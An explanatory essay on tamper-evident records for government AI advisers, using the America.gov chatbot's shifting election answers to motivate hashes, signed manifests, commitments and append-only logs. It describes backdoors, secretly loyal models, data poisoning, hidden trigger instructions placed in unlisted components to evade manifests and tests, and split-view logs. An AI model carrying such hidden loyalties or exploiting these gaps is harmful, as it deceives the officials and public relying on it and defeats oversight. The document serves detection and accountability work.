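# Tamper-evident records of a government AI adviser's configuration and outputs

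## Why changes to a government AI adviser are hard to see

An AI adviser is an AI system that a government uses to inform its decisions, not to carry them out. Its answers depend on the question and on its configuration, which consists of the model it runs, the standing instructions its operator has written, the documents it can search, the filters on its output, and some smaller settings. The operator can change any of these, and the people who rely on the advice will see at most that the answers differ. Tamper-evident records can make such changes detectable afterwards. The techniques come from computer security, where engineers already use them to check that a software update is the one its maker released. Applying them to an AI adviser raises the technical problem of what to record and how, and the political problem of who would be in a position to check the records.

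### America.gov, 29 and 30 September 2026

A recent case shows the difficulty, although it involves a chatbot for the public rather than one that advises officials. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers questions from government sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. When asked who had won the 2020 presidential election, which Trump claims to have won, the chatbot at first named Joe Biden and cited the National Archives' tally of 306 electoral votes to 232, TheWrap reported. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, reports that the replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that the site could not answer "political questions". It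 gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The next day, AFP's reporters asked again about fraud in the 2020 election, and the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said in a statement that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", which doesn't establish whether anyone had edited the chatbot.

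*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that answers also differed within a single morning when Axios staff asked the questions from different places. Lotz got a refusal at around 9:15, and so did an editor in New Jersey, but a colleague in northwest Arkansas got the election result. In Jacksonville, Florida, the response varied with the phrasing. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers much like those from just after the launch.

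The fullest set of before-and-after answers is in The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*. On the first day, for instance, the chatbot answered a question about Trump's budget law with a Congressional Budget Office figure of 10.4 million people left without health insurance by 2034. On the second day, it refused to estimate the effects of legislation. The magazine infers that someone at the General Services Administration (GSA) had altered the chatbot. The pairs are good evidence that the answers changed, but much weaker evidence of who changed them, or even that anyone did. AFP's findings also differ from the magazine's. The New Republic relays a refusal on 30 September to answer whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, but AFP's reporters asked a similar question that day and got a rebuttal based on official price data.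 Both reports can be true, but if they are, the chatbot's behaviour was less uniform than the magazine's headline suggests.

Lotz also collected innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, pointed out that a question may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political. Language models' output is partly random, so a borderline question can get an answer on one try and a refusal on the next under the same configuration. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. The site reuses some answers for up to two hours, so two people asking at the same moment may receive text generated at different times. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for independent AI evaluation, agreed that chance could be the cause but thought the guardrails might equally be steering the output towards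 what the president or his party wanted.

Outsiders could have partly settled the matter by asking more often. If the chatbot answers a given question with some fixed probability and each try is independent, the chance of ten answers in a row on one day followed by ten refusals in a row on the next is at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, whatever the fixed probability is. Such a result would almost rule out chance. But the reporters were asking a handful of questions in varying words, and if the site reuses stored answers, ten identical replies may be one reply served ten times. Even a clear result would show only that the behaviour had changed, not whether the cause was a new instruction, a new model, or a change in how the site divides its questions between Gemini and Grok.

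Outsiders could not tell which part of the system had changed. One refusal that Lotz received said the chatbot answered only questions on "U.S. government services and official information", which reads like an instruction written for this site. But the chatbot could have had that instruction from the start and applied it unevenly. A refusal could also come from the AI company rather than the government, since AI companies have their own policies on election questions. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists refusing the query as one of four approaches that the companies take.

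The time of the change is just as uncertain. The Associated Press saw refusals during the launch, Axios saw both refusals and answers the next morning, and by the afternoon at least one reporter was getting answers again. These reports could reflect an edit and its reversal, several edits reaching users at different times, or no edit.

If someone ordered the change, the order could have come from the White House, the GSA, the National Design Studio (the federal office that built the site), Google or xAI. According to Fortune's headline, the White House made the chatbot stop, but the sentence beneath it describes the site itself as "modifying its answers". The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions. The White House fact sheet named no AI company, according to Engadget's *There's now an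 official US government AI chatbot*, so the public learned that the site used Gemini from Google, and that it used Grok from an interview with Joe Gebbia, who heads the design studio. Engadget also notes that, under its privacy policy, the site does not retain users' messages. That is a reasonable protection for people asking about benefits, but it leaves outsiders with mostly screenshots and press reports as evidence of the first day's answers.

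No public account of what changed seems to have appeared since. The public administration scholar Moynihan writes in *America.gov* that he tried the site about a week after the launch and found it basically reliable, though it would not comment on some political matters. He is more worried about the government websites that the chatbot draws on. When the political scientist Dan Drezner asked it whether vaccines cause autism, he got no useful response, which Moynihan attributes to the state of the information that the federal health agency now publishes. If he is right, officials can change the chatbot's answers by changing what agencies publish, without modifying the chatbot itself.

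When outsiders have learned more about a change of this kind, the information has usually come from inside. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, is closer to a true AI adviser because its users are officials. In early 2026 the department switched it from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, after Trump directed agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's tools. Outsiders know what changed, why and roughly when because the directive was public and reporters obtained an internal document, which they describe in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). According to the same document, a side effect of the switch was that the chatbot's data now ended in May 2024. Although the directive was about a supplier and not about any particular answer, an official who asked StateChat about a recent event could have received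 quite different help before and after the switch.

### Weights, system prompts, hashes and signatures

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and determine how the model responds to any text. To change the weights, someone has to train the model further or replace it with another, as the State Department did. Reading the file is of little use to an inspector, who cannot tell from the numbers what the model will say about an election.

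The system prompt is much easier to change. It contains the operator's standing instructions, written in ordinary text, which the model receives before any user's question and which users do not normally see. Adding one sentence that tells the model to avoid political commentary may be enough to produce refusals like those on America.gov. An operator can add or delete that sentence in a minute without changing the weights.

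A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or a whole model. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest edit gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two different files can share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. A person who noted the hash of a system prompt on Tuesday can check on Wednesday whether the file has changed, without keeping a copy. If the two hashes differ, the file has been edited, but the person can't tell from the hashes whether the edit corrected a spelling mistake or forbade a topic.

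A hash does not show who computed it. Anyone can compute one, and anyone who can replace a file can replace the hash stored next to it. Digital signatures address this part of the problem. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that everyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a file, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that the file has not changed since. If an office had to sign each new version of the system prompt, outsiders could tie each version to that office's key. They would still not know whether the person holding the key acted freely or at someone else's request.

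In a tamper-evident system, a change leaves a trace that someone can find afterwards, but the system does not prevent the change. The seal on a medicine jar works this way. Anybody can break it, but the next person to pick up the jar can see that it is broken, provided that they look and know what an intact seal looks like. A tamper-proof system, which nobody could alter, is hardly a realistic aim for an adviser that runs on its operator's own machines. It is not obviously desirable either, since operators need to correct errors.

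Suppose the operators of America.gov had published signed hashes of the whole configuration at launch and again the next morning. Matching hashes would have ruled out a change in anything they covered, leaving chance, stored answers and the mixture of two models as the likely explanations. Different hashes would have shown that something had changed between those two times, and a separate hash for each part would have shown which part. Reporters would still have had to investigate the motive. All this assumes that the published hashes described the system that was actually answering the public. A dishonest operator could publish hashes of a different configuration, and proving that the hashes describe the live system requires additional technical measures.

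### Behind the leader's back, or on the leader's orders

Who should hold the records depends greatly on whether the government's leader is responsible for a change or is its victim, a distinction the discussion so far has not made.

Someone other than the leader might alter the adviser, such as a subordinate who wants a rival ministry to look bad, a vendor with a commercial stake in the advice, or a foreign intelligence service. By xAI's own account, something like this has already happened inside the company. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly withheld results that named Musk and Trump as spreaders of misinformation, and that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change to the prompt without approval.

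*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes more serious versions of this worry. An AI system with "secret loyalties" appears to serve its institution but works for someone else's interests. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely to arrange this, but also names government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. In another scenario, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it so that it tells all of them at once that a coup has broad support and has already happened.

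Forethought recommends, among other countermeasures, that developers take a hash, or fingerprint, of a model's weights straight after training, store it in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. This would detect later changes to the weights. It would not detect a loyalty that someone had put there during training, because the hash would be taken from the already compromised model, or an edit to the prompt like the one xAI described.

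The leader may instead have the adviser altered. Forethought expects heads of state to press for AI systems that put their commands first. It argues that they have reason to do so even if they have no plan to seize power, since an obedient system serves whatever goals they already have. In one of its scenarios, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch prioritise presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality, and gets his way despite resignations and an outcry in the press. Forethought argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who have sometimes balked at their orders, and that AI systems loyal to one person would remove this check.

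Forethought's scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed when it wrote them, and it judged that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent system would have been very difficult at that time. But a leader who only wants more agreeable advice doesn't need such advanced AI. Retuning, which means changing any part of the configuration so that the advice changes, can be as simple as adding one line to the system prompt. This smaller abuse is therefore possible now, however likely or unlikely an AI-enabled coup may be.

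How useful a hash is depends on whether the leader ordered the change. A leader who fears subordinates or spies wants the records to work. He can pay for them, have people he trusts compare them, and punish whoever is responsible for a mismatch, all in secret if he likes. If he ordered the change himself, he learns nothing from a mismatch. The record is then useful only under conditions that technical strength does not provide: someone else must hold a trustworthy copy and be able to act on it or at least say what it shows, and the leader must care that they know.

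In real cases, it may be hard to tell whether a leader ordered a change or an official made it behind the leader's back. An official who sees a chatbot embarrass the president on live television might change its instructions without asking anyone, believing the president would want this. Formally, that is a change behind the leader's back, but the leader may be delighted with it. Conversely, a leader who had ordered a change could blame an over-eager employee. Signatures would help a little by showing whose key approved the new version, but they would not record a spoken order.

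Most published designs for such records come from democracies and companies, and were written with courts, agencies and AI developers in mind. Forethought says that its account of the danger applies under any political system but that its analysis of countermeasures is specific to democratic nations, though it thinks many of the principles carry over. It wants developers to share information with people including legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and, where possible, journalists. An autocrat may face none of these people, or may have appointed them all. No scheme written for an autocrat's adviser has come to light, though one may exist. Applying the existing designs to such an adviser is therefore an extrapolation, and a riskier one when the autocrat is the person changing the adviser.

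## Hashing the model, its instructions and its settings

If the operators of America.gov had published signed hashes at launch, the hashes would have helped detect changes only to the things they covered. A manifest is a signed list with a hash for every part of the configuration. Outsiders compare later manifests with the first one, which is the baseline. If an operator edits something the manifest omits, the published hashes stay the same and the comparison shows no change.

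### What belongs on the list

The weights and the system prompt are the obvious entries, but several less visible parts can also change the advice.

| Part | What it does | What outsiders miss if the manifest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any text | Retraining, or a different model under the same name |
| Compressed copy of the weights | Lets the model run on cheaper machines | Tampering after the developer signed the original |
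| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | A new line that forbids a topic |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Cut text into pieces and wrap the prompt and the question into one input | Instructions hidden in the wrapping |
| Document store and search rule | Supply the texts that the adviser draws on | Removal of an unwelcome report, or a rule that ranks it last |
| Tools | Let the adviser calculate or query databases | A query that leaves out inconvenient figures |
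| Filters | Block or rewrite questions and answers | Edits to an answer after the model has finished it |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters an answer | More erratic answers, or repeated draws until one pleases |
| Routing rule | Picks the model that answers a given question | Diversion of sensitive questions to a more pliant model |
| Software versions | Run everything above | A changed library that alters text on its way through |

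Signing schemes for AI models tend to cover only the weights. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), for instance, describes a prototype in which the developer signs a SHA-256 hash of the finished model, and the server checks the hash and the signature before it loads the file. This would detect a swapped model but not an extra sentence in the system prompt. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) notes the same gap in Microsoft's and Google's model-signing initiatives.

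*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what an incomplete manifest can miss. The researchers made a manifest covering six components of a small AI system, then changed things it did not cover, so every hash still matched. One was the temperature, a sampling setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs. Adding an instruction to the chat template changed 77.5% of them.

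Operators often run a compressed copy of a model, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. The developer's signature covers the original file, but the copy usually comes from somebody else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that whoever makes the copy can put a backdoor into it, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, and still sign it validly. The paper proposes a further manifest listing the inputs to the conversion, so that anybody can repeat it and compare the results. A government adviser's manifest should therefore contain the hash of the file that the machines actually load and a record of how that file was made from the developer's original.

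Documents and tools are harder to record with a hash. An operator can hash a stored collection of reports, but not the live websites that a chatbot like America.gov draws on, where Moynihan saw the greater danger. The hash of a tool's description covers what the adviser can request from a statistics database, but the figures returned may change without changing the hash. A manifest can therefore identify these sources but not their future contents.

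Hashing the whole configuration takes little more work than hashing part of it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving how a commercial AI service produced an answer, lists configuration items from the tokenizer to "hidden injections", which users of the service do not see. Everything on that list except the weights is small.

### Building the manifest

Suppose the adviser runs a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 140 GB. The operator could compute a single SHA-256 hash of the whole file, which would reveal any change. A Merkle tree takes hardly more computation and lets people check parts of the file separately.

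To build one, the operator cuts the file into 140,000 blocks of one megabyte and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left || right)

Here H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that one value directly follows the other. The first round leaves 70,000 hashes, the next leaves 35,000, and so on. Any hash that lacks a partner moves up unchanged. After 18 rounds there is a single hash, called the root. If someone alters one bit of the file, the hash of its block changes, and so does each hash above it, up to the root.

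A person who trusts the root can check one block without having the other 139,999. They recompute the path to the root from that block and at most 18 neighbouring hashes (576 bytes). Checking a hundred random blocks would almost certainly expose a retraining that touched most of the file, but it would catch a single altered block only about once in 1,400 attempts. To rule out small edits, someone has to hash all 140 GB, which is feasible on ordinary hardware.

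The remaining parts are small enough to hash whole, once the operator has chosen a standard format for them. Two settings files with the same meaning can have different hashes because one has an extra space or lists the settings in a different order. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which covers a model's requests to outside tools, solves this by converting every manifest to a standard form before hashing it. Doing the same for an adviser's files would prevent many false alarms.

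The operator then writes the list, giving each part's name, version and hash on its own line. For the weights, the hash is the Merkle root. The operator adds the date, signs the list with its private key and publishes it.

### What a mismatch shows

The label on a changed hash shows whether the prompt or the weights changed, but the hash doesn't show by how much. If the operator inserts the word "not" into the system prompt on Monday and installs a fully retrained model on Tuesday, one hash in the manifest changes each day, and the one-word edit looks as large as the retraining. An inspector with all the block hashes of the old and new weight files could count the blocks that differ, but the count is a poor guide to the effect on the advice, since even light retraining can shift nearly every weight a little.

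In an example from Su and colleagues, the prompt's hash changes from one beginning c23ca1 to one beginning f957c9, while the other five entries match. The prompt contained an unauthorised instruction, but a harmless edit would also have changed the hash. When the researchers reworded a prompt or installed a minor software update, the hash comparison failed even though every decision stayed the same. They recommend treating a mismatch as a change for a person to review.

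The reviewer will probably want to put the same questions to the old and the new configuration. Su and colleagues derive a limit on what this can reveal. Let ε be the average difference between the two configurations' answers to the kind of question being asked, on a scale from 0, where every possible answer is equally likely under both, to 1, where the answers never overlap. For any test that uses N questions,

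P(alarm | changed) − P(alarm | unchanged) ≤ Nε

If ε is zero, the test does no better than chance, however many questions it uses. Otherwise, about (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) questions are enough to keep the probability of error below δ. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with a 5% error rate would take roughly 740 questions. This assumes the tester already knows what sort of difference to look for.

An edit can cause harm without changing a system's answers to ordinary questions. Su and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only if a certain word appeared in the question. Every decision on their ordinary test set matched the original system's, but 81% of the outputs were harmful on 58 questions that contained the word. The edit changed the prompt's hash, so the manifest revealed it without any test questions. The researchers then moved the same hidden instruction into the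 chat template, which their manifest omitted, and neither the hashes nor the ordinary tests detected it.

These experiments used fairly small models and mostly artificial tasks. The researchers also computed the hashes honestly, so the hashes' perfect record on the listed components follows from the set-up. The experiments do show that a short edit requiring few resources can go undetected by many test questions, and that leaving a single component off the manifest can be enough to hide an edit.

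### Committing to a secret prompt

A government may have good reasons for keeping a system prompt secret. The prompt might explain how to handle classified material or list tricks the adviser should resist. In that case the operator can publish a commitment, a value that binds the operator to a text without revealing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on how to hold automated government decisions to account, compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope.

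An ordinary hash would commit the operator to a prompt, but it might not keep a short prompt secret. For example, a reporter might have a leaked copy of last month's prompt and suspect that the operator has since added a sentence forbidding some topic. If there are 1,000 plausible topics, 50 ways to word the ban and 20 places to put it, the reporter has a million candidate prompts, which a laptop can hash in seconds. If one of those hashes matches the published hash, the reporter has found the new prompt.

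The remedy is to mix in a random value before hashing:

c = H(r || m)

Here m is the secret prompt, r is a string of 256 random bits that the operator also keeps secret, and c is the commitment it publishes. The reporter would now have to try each candidate with all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of r, which is far too many for any computer. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c.

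The operator can't substitute a milder prompt later, because it would need a different pair of values that gives the same c, and finding one is as impractical as finding any other two inputs that share a hash. The length of r must be fixed in advance, because otherwise the operator could claim that the first few words of the real prompt were part of the random value.

Commitments make manifests slightly harder to compare. If the operator picked a new r every day, c would change every day even if the prompt did not. Outsiders therefore need a rule that c stays the same until the prompt changes. They also need to know whether the operator reuses the old r when it goes back to an earlier prompt. If it does, the old c reappears and the reversal is public, which would have been useful to know in the case of America.gov. If it picks a new r, outsiders see only another change.

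Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can still cheat by committing to gibberish, or by destroying the value that opens the commitment. Others will then see that the operator can't open the commitment, but they won't learn what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight authority could punish the failure and assume the worst about the missing text, much as American courts may when a party has deliberately destroyed electronic evidence. This requires an authority that can punish the government.

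### One policy for every case

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the chance of producing a convincing proof is negligible. For example, an operator could prove that the prompt it committed to contains none of the names on a public list of opposition politicians. The verifier would learn nothing else about the prompt, including whether it refers to those politicians in some other way.

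Kroll and colleagues combine such proofs with commitments to show what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an agency decided every case under announced rules and applied them consistently. For each case, the agency publishes commitments to its decision policy (A), the facts of the case (B) and the outcome (C). It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the policy in A, applied to the facts in B, produces the outcome in C. The public sees neither the policy nor anybody's private data. If A is identical in every case, the agency used one policy throughout. If the agency published A long before it knew the facts, it can't have shaped the policy around a particular person's file. A court can later order the agency to open the commitments.

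Kroll and colleagues use the example of the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as a sign of secret collaboration. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results. Publishing the software and the applications would violate applicants' privacy, and outsiders still couldn't check the results because nobody can reproduce the random numbers the program draws. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to the software in the Federal Register well before the draw, then a commitment to the applications, and finally a proof that the software and the applications yield the announced winners. They concede that it is harder to prove that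 the department has not added applications from fictitious people.

The random numbers also need protection, since an official could run the lottery repeatedly and announce the result he liked best. The solution is to generate all the randomness from one short number, the seed, and to choose the seed in a way that no interested party controls, such as a public draw combined with a value the department committed to earlier. An AI adviser poses the same risk because its answers are partly random. An aide could ask a question twenty times and show the cabinet only the most convenient answer, without changing the configuration. A manifest that fixed the rule for choosing seeds would make this harder, although the aide could still reword the question.

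Extending the scheme to a political adviser is again an extrapolation. The manifest would serve as the policy, the minister's question and the retrieved documents as the facts, and the advice as the outcome. A government could then show that the leader and his ministers had all consulted the same configuration, or that the same adviser had praised one ministry's budget and criticised another's. Such proofs are far harder to produce for a large language model than for a lottery.

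Fixing the policy in advance also protects less in this setting. An agency that commits to its rules before it knows whom they will affect cannot tailor them to particular people. But a leader already knows what he wants to hear, and he can commit on the first day to a prompt that tells the adviser to support the president's positions. The adviser would then follow that instruction on every question, and every proof would be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a policy a good one.

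### Recording legitimate updates

An adviser needs regular changes because its documents go out of date, its software needs security fixes, and its model will seem poor within a year or two. Most mismatches will therefore have innocent causes, and if the manifest didn't record the reasons for changes, everyone would soon learn to ignore it.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe the sort of record that would help. They want several people to authorise a new model before it goes into use, and someone independent to check that the running model is the authorised one. The log should document who approved the deployment, what tests took place and how the model is supposed to behave. They are writing about new models, but the same record would suit any change to the configuration. An entry for an adviser could contain:

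- the hashes of the old and the new manifest, and the time of the switch
- the signatures of the officials who approved it
- the reason they gave
- the results of one set of test questions under both configurations

When StateChat switched models, such an entry would have shown a new hash for the weights, the name of an approving official and a reference to the president's directive. Test questions about recent events would have revealed, without a leak, that the new model's data ended earlier than the old model's.

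The tests are the weak point of such an entry. Su and colleagues found that tests caught a change only when some of the questions touched the behaviour that had changed, and an operator that chooses its own questions can avoid those. To prevent this, an independent body could write the questions, publish a commitment to them before the update, and reveal them only when both configurations are ready for testing. Testers also have to ask each configuration every question many times, since a single refusal may be chance.

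The entry would not prove that the stated reason is true. An official who wants a topic banned could write "security update". The record would still tie a named person to that explanation, and a reporter or a successor could compare that explanation with the prompt if the prompt were ever disclosed.

Operators would be under strong pressure to skip the procedure. Kroll and colleagues note that many American jurisdictions require certification of voting software, but that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions to get a bug fix or a new feature. An adviser's operator will face emergencies as well. An emergency route that requires fewer signatures beforehand and a full entry within a day or so would be better than a strict rule that people routinely break. Recording routine changes separately also helps. If the document store changes every night and has its own line in the manifest,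 a change to the prompt on the same night still stands out.

### A baseline that is already compromised

A manifest, like the fingerprints Forethought recommends, cannot reveal a bias or backdoor that was already in the model when it was first hashed.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what cryptography and AI can do for each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list as a misconception the idea that knowing which model is running establishes that it behaves as its users expect. They add that there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor, even for someone who has the weights. Records of the training data would not establish that the model behaves as expected either, because the records may be false, the result also depends on the training procedure, and training involves so much randomness that an auditor who repeated it would get different weights.

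The survey describes some attempts to prove how a model was trained. With a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to the training data and the weights, gives a zero-knowledge proof that the weights resulted from training on that data, and later answers auditors' queries about both. An auditor could ask, for instance, how many of the training documents came from state media. But proofs of training are substantially harder to produce than proofs of a single answer, and the survey lists feasible audits of modern training as an open research question. For now, auditors have to examine the finished model.

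Auditors' chances of finding a flaw in the adviser depend on the kind of flaw. Banerjee and Aarne regard a systematic political bias as relatively easy to detect, because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. This is encouraging, since bias is the most likely flaw when a leader wants agreeable advice. It is harder to agree on what an unbiased answer would be, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that a government could provide an uncontroversial assessment. If the adviser derives from a publicly released model, auditors may avoid part of that dispute by putting the same questions to both. If only the adviser praises the president's economic record, the operator has to explain the difference, whatever the neutral answer may be.

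Backdoors are much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne think that auditors who only question the model are unlikely to uncover one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Such audits never detected this when the auditors didn't know which politician to ask about, and usually missed it even when they did. Auditors of a leader's adviser would at least know to check first for loyalty to that leader.

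Auditors who can examine the weights have had better results, mostly on small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models, but also reports ways to defeat the method. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model in that evaluation had 14 billion weights, a fifth as many as the adviser imagined above, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

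Microsoft's scanner lets the model generate text freely and relies on the trigger appearing in that text. This works less well if the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appeared when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with that trigger. A backdoor in a political adviser would probably also be triggered by a subject, since a question about a rival or a disputed border can be worded in many ways.

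Auditors could also inspect the training data, if the developer lets them. Lamerton and Roger had more success with this than with questioning the model. But Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. Such documents are easy to overlook among billions. They also cite an attack whose poisoned examples got past a filter that had been given exact instructions on what to look for.

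The rest of the baseline is easier to audit, because a person with access can read the system prompt, the filters and the routing rule, and look for gaps in the document store. An operator can also reduce the problem by starting from a model it did not train. Allen and colleagues note that developers can publish hashes of models whose weights are public, so that users can confirm they have an unmodified copy. If the adviser's weights match such a hash, its government has not retrained them, although the developer may have built in biases or backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's work, which would help unless they all had the same flaw.

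A clean audit is more useful with a hash attached, because the finding applies to the same weights for as long as the hash matches. If the audit missed something, though, a matching hash can prolong false confidence in those weights. Detection methods are improving, and a better scanner may one day find what today's scanners miss. Auditors could then run it on the old weights and use the hash to confirm that they had the right file, provided that someone has kept all 140 GB.

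## Append-only logs and how outsiders check them

A manifest describes the adviser's configuration at one moment. To learn what the configuration was last spring, or how often it has changed since, outsiders need the whole series of manifests, and they need to know that nobody has edited the old ones. An append-only log is built for this purpose. The operator can add entries, but anyone who has kept certain earlier values can detect whether the operator later altered or removed an entry.

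### A chain of four changes

Suppose an operator changes the configuration four times one spring and logs each change with the new manifest and the stated reason. The operator also computes a chain value for each entry by hashing the previous chain value together with the new entry. In June, reporters start asking about the budget, and the operator rewrites the second entry to describe a spelling correction.

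| Entry | What changed | Chain value | After the edit to e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Security fix | v₁ = H(e₁) | Still matches |
| e₂ | New line in the system prompt about the budget | v₂ = H(v₁ \|\| e₂) | No longer matches |
| e₃ | More reports in the document store | v₃ = H(v₂ \|\| e₃) | No longer matches |
| e₄ | New weights | v₄ = H(v₃ \|\| e₄) | No longer matches |

A reader who recomputes the chain from the edited entries gets the old v₁ but a different v₂. Each value depends on the one before it, so all later values also differ from those stored in the log. Deleting the entry would have the same effect.

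An operator who holds the only copy can hide the edit by recomputing v₂, v₃ and v₄, which takes three hashes and a tiny fraction of a second and leaves the chain with no internal errors. Somebody who first sees the log in June cannot tell it from an unaltered one without an earlier record to compare it with. The original v₄, a 64-character value, would expose the edit if somebody had written it down in May, because the operator has no practical way to find a different set of entries that produces the same v₄. A note of v₁ alone would not expose it, since the edit came later in the chain.

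The operator could also drop e₄ altogether. A reader who last noted v₃ would find nothing wrong, so the operator needs to share each value with outsiders soon after making the entry.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, designed such a chain so that inventors could prove when they had written down an idea. They worried that a time-stamping service might help a client backdate a document. In their scheme, each client's certificate contains data from the certificate before it, and the service tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a date can check it against the next client's certificate, then the one after that. The service can cheat only by preparing a false chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". The scheme relies on some clients keeping their certificates. An AI adviser's log might have only one client, the government,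 so outsiders would have to collect the chain's values instead.

### Tree heads and two kinds of proof

Checking one entry in a long chain means going through many others. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype, which arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB. The same structure lets an inspector check one block of a weight file.

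The log's operator signs the tree's root together with the number of entries and the time, and this signed summary is the tree head. With seven entries, the tree looks like this, where h1-4 is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

```
                   root
              /            \
          h1-4              h5-7
         /    \            /    \
     h1-2      h3-4     h5-6     h7
     /  \      /  \     /  \
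   h1    h2  h3    h4 h5    h6
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 4, a reader hashes the entry to get h4 and asks the operator for h3, h1-2 and h5-7. The reader combines h3 with h4, combines the result with h1-2, and combines that with h5-7. If the final value equals the root in the tree head, entry 4 is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the reader saved the tree head when the log had four entries, so the saved root is h1-4, and the log now has seven. The operator has to supply only h5-7. The reader combines it with h1-4 and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find any value that made the reader's old h1-4 fit. If the saved head instead covers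 three entries, the operator supplies h3, h4, h1-2 and h5-7. The reader rebuilds the old root from h1-2 and h3, and builds the new root from all four hashes.

Both proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Twenty levels are enough for about a million entries. An inclusion proof for a log of that size contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. A consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes, according to the bound in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for logs of website certificates.

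A log of one adviser's configuration would probably never reach a million entries. At ten changes a day, that would take about 270 years, so a journalist could download the whole log and recompute everything. Short proofs become useful when a device has to check the log before every answer, or when many agencies share one log.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator is dishonest, which suits a government's log of its own adviser. They stress that the tree only makes checking efficient, and that somebody still has to do it. If the operator knows that nobody will audit a particular tree head, it can tamper with the entries covered by that head. Their design needs at least one incorruptible auditor.

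### Split views

An operator can pass all of these checks and still deceive readers by keeping two logs, which is called a split view. It could show auditors a log that omits the line about the budget, and show the ministries another that matches the adviser they use. Both logs would be append-only, and every reader would get valid proofs for the version they saw.

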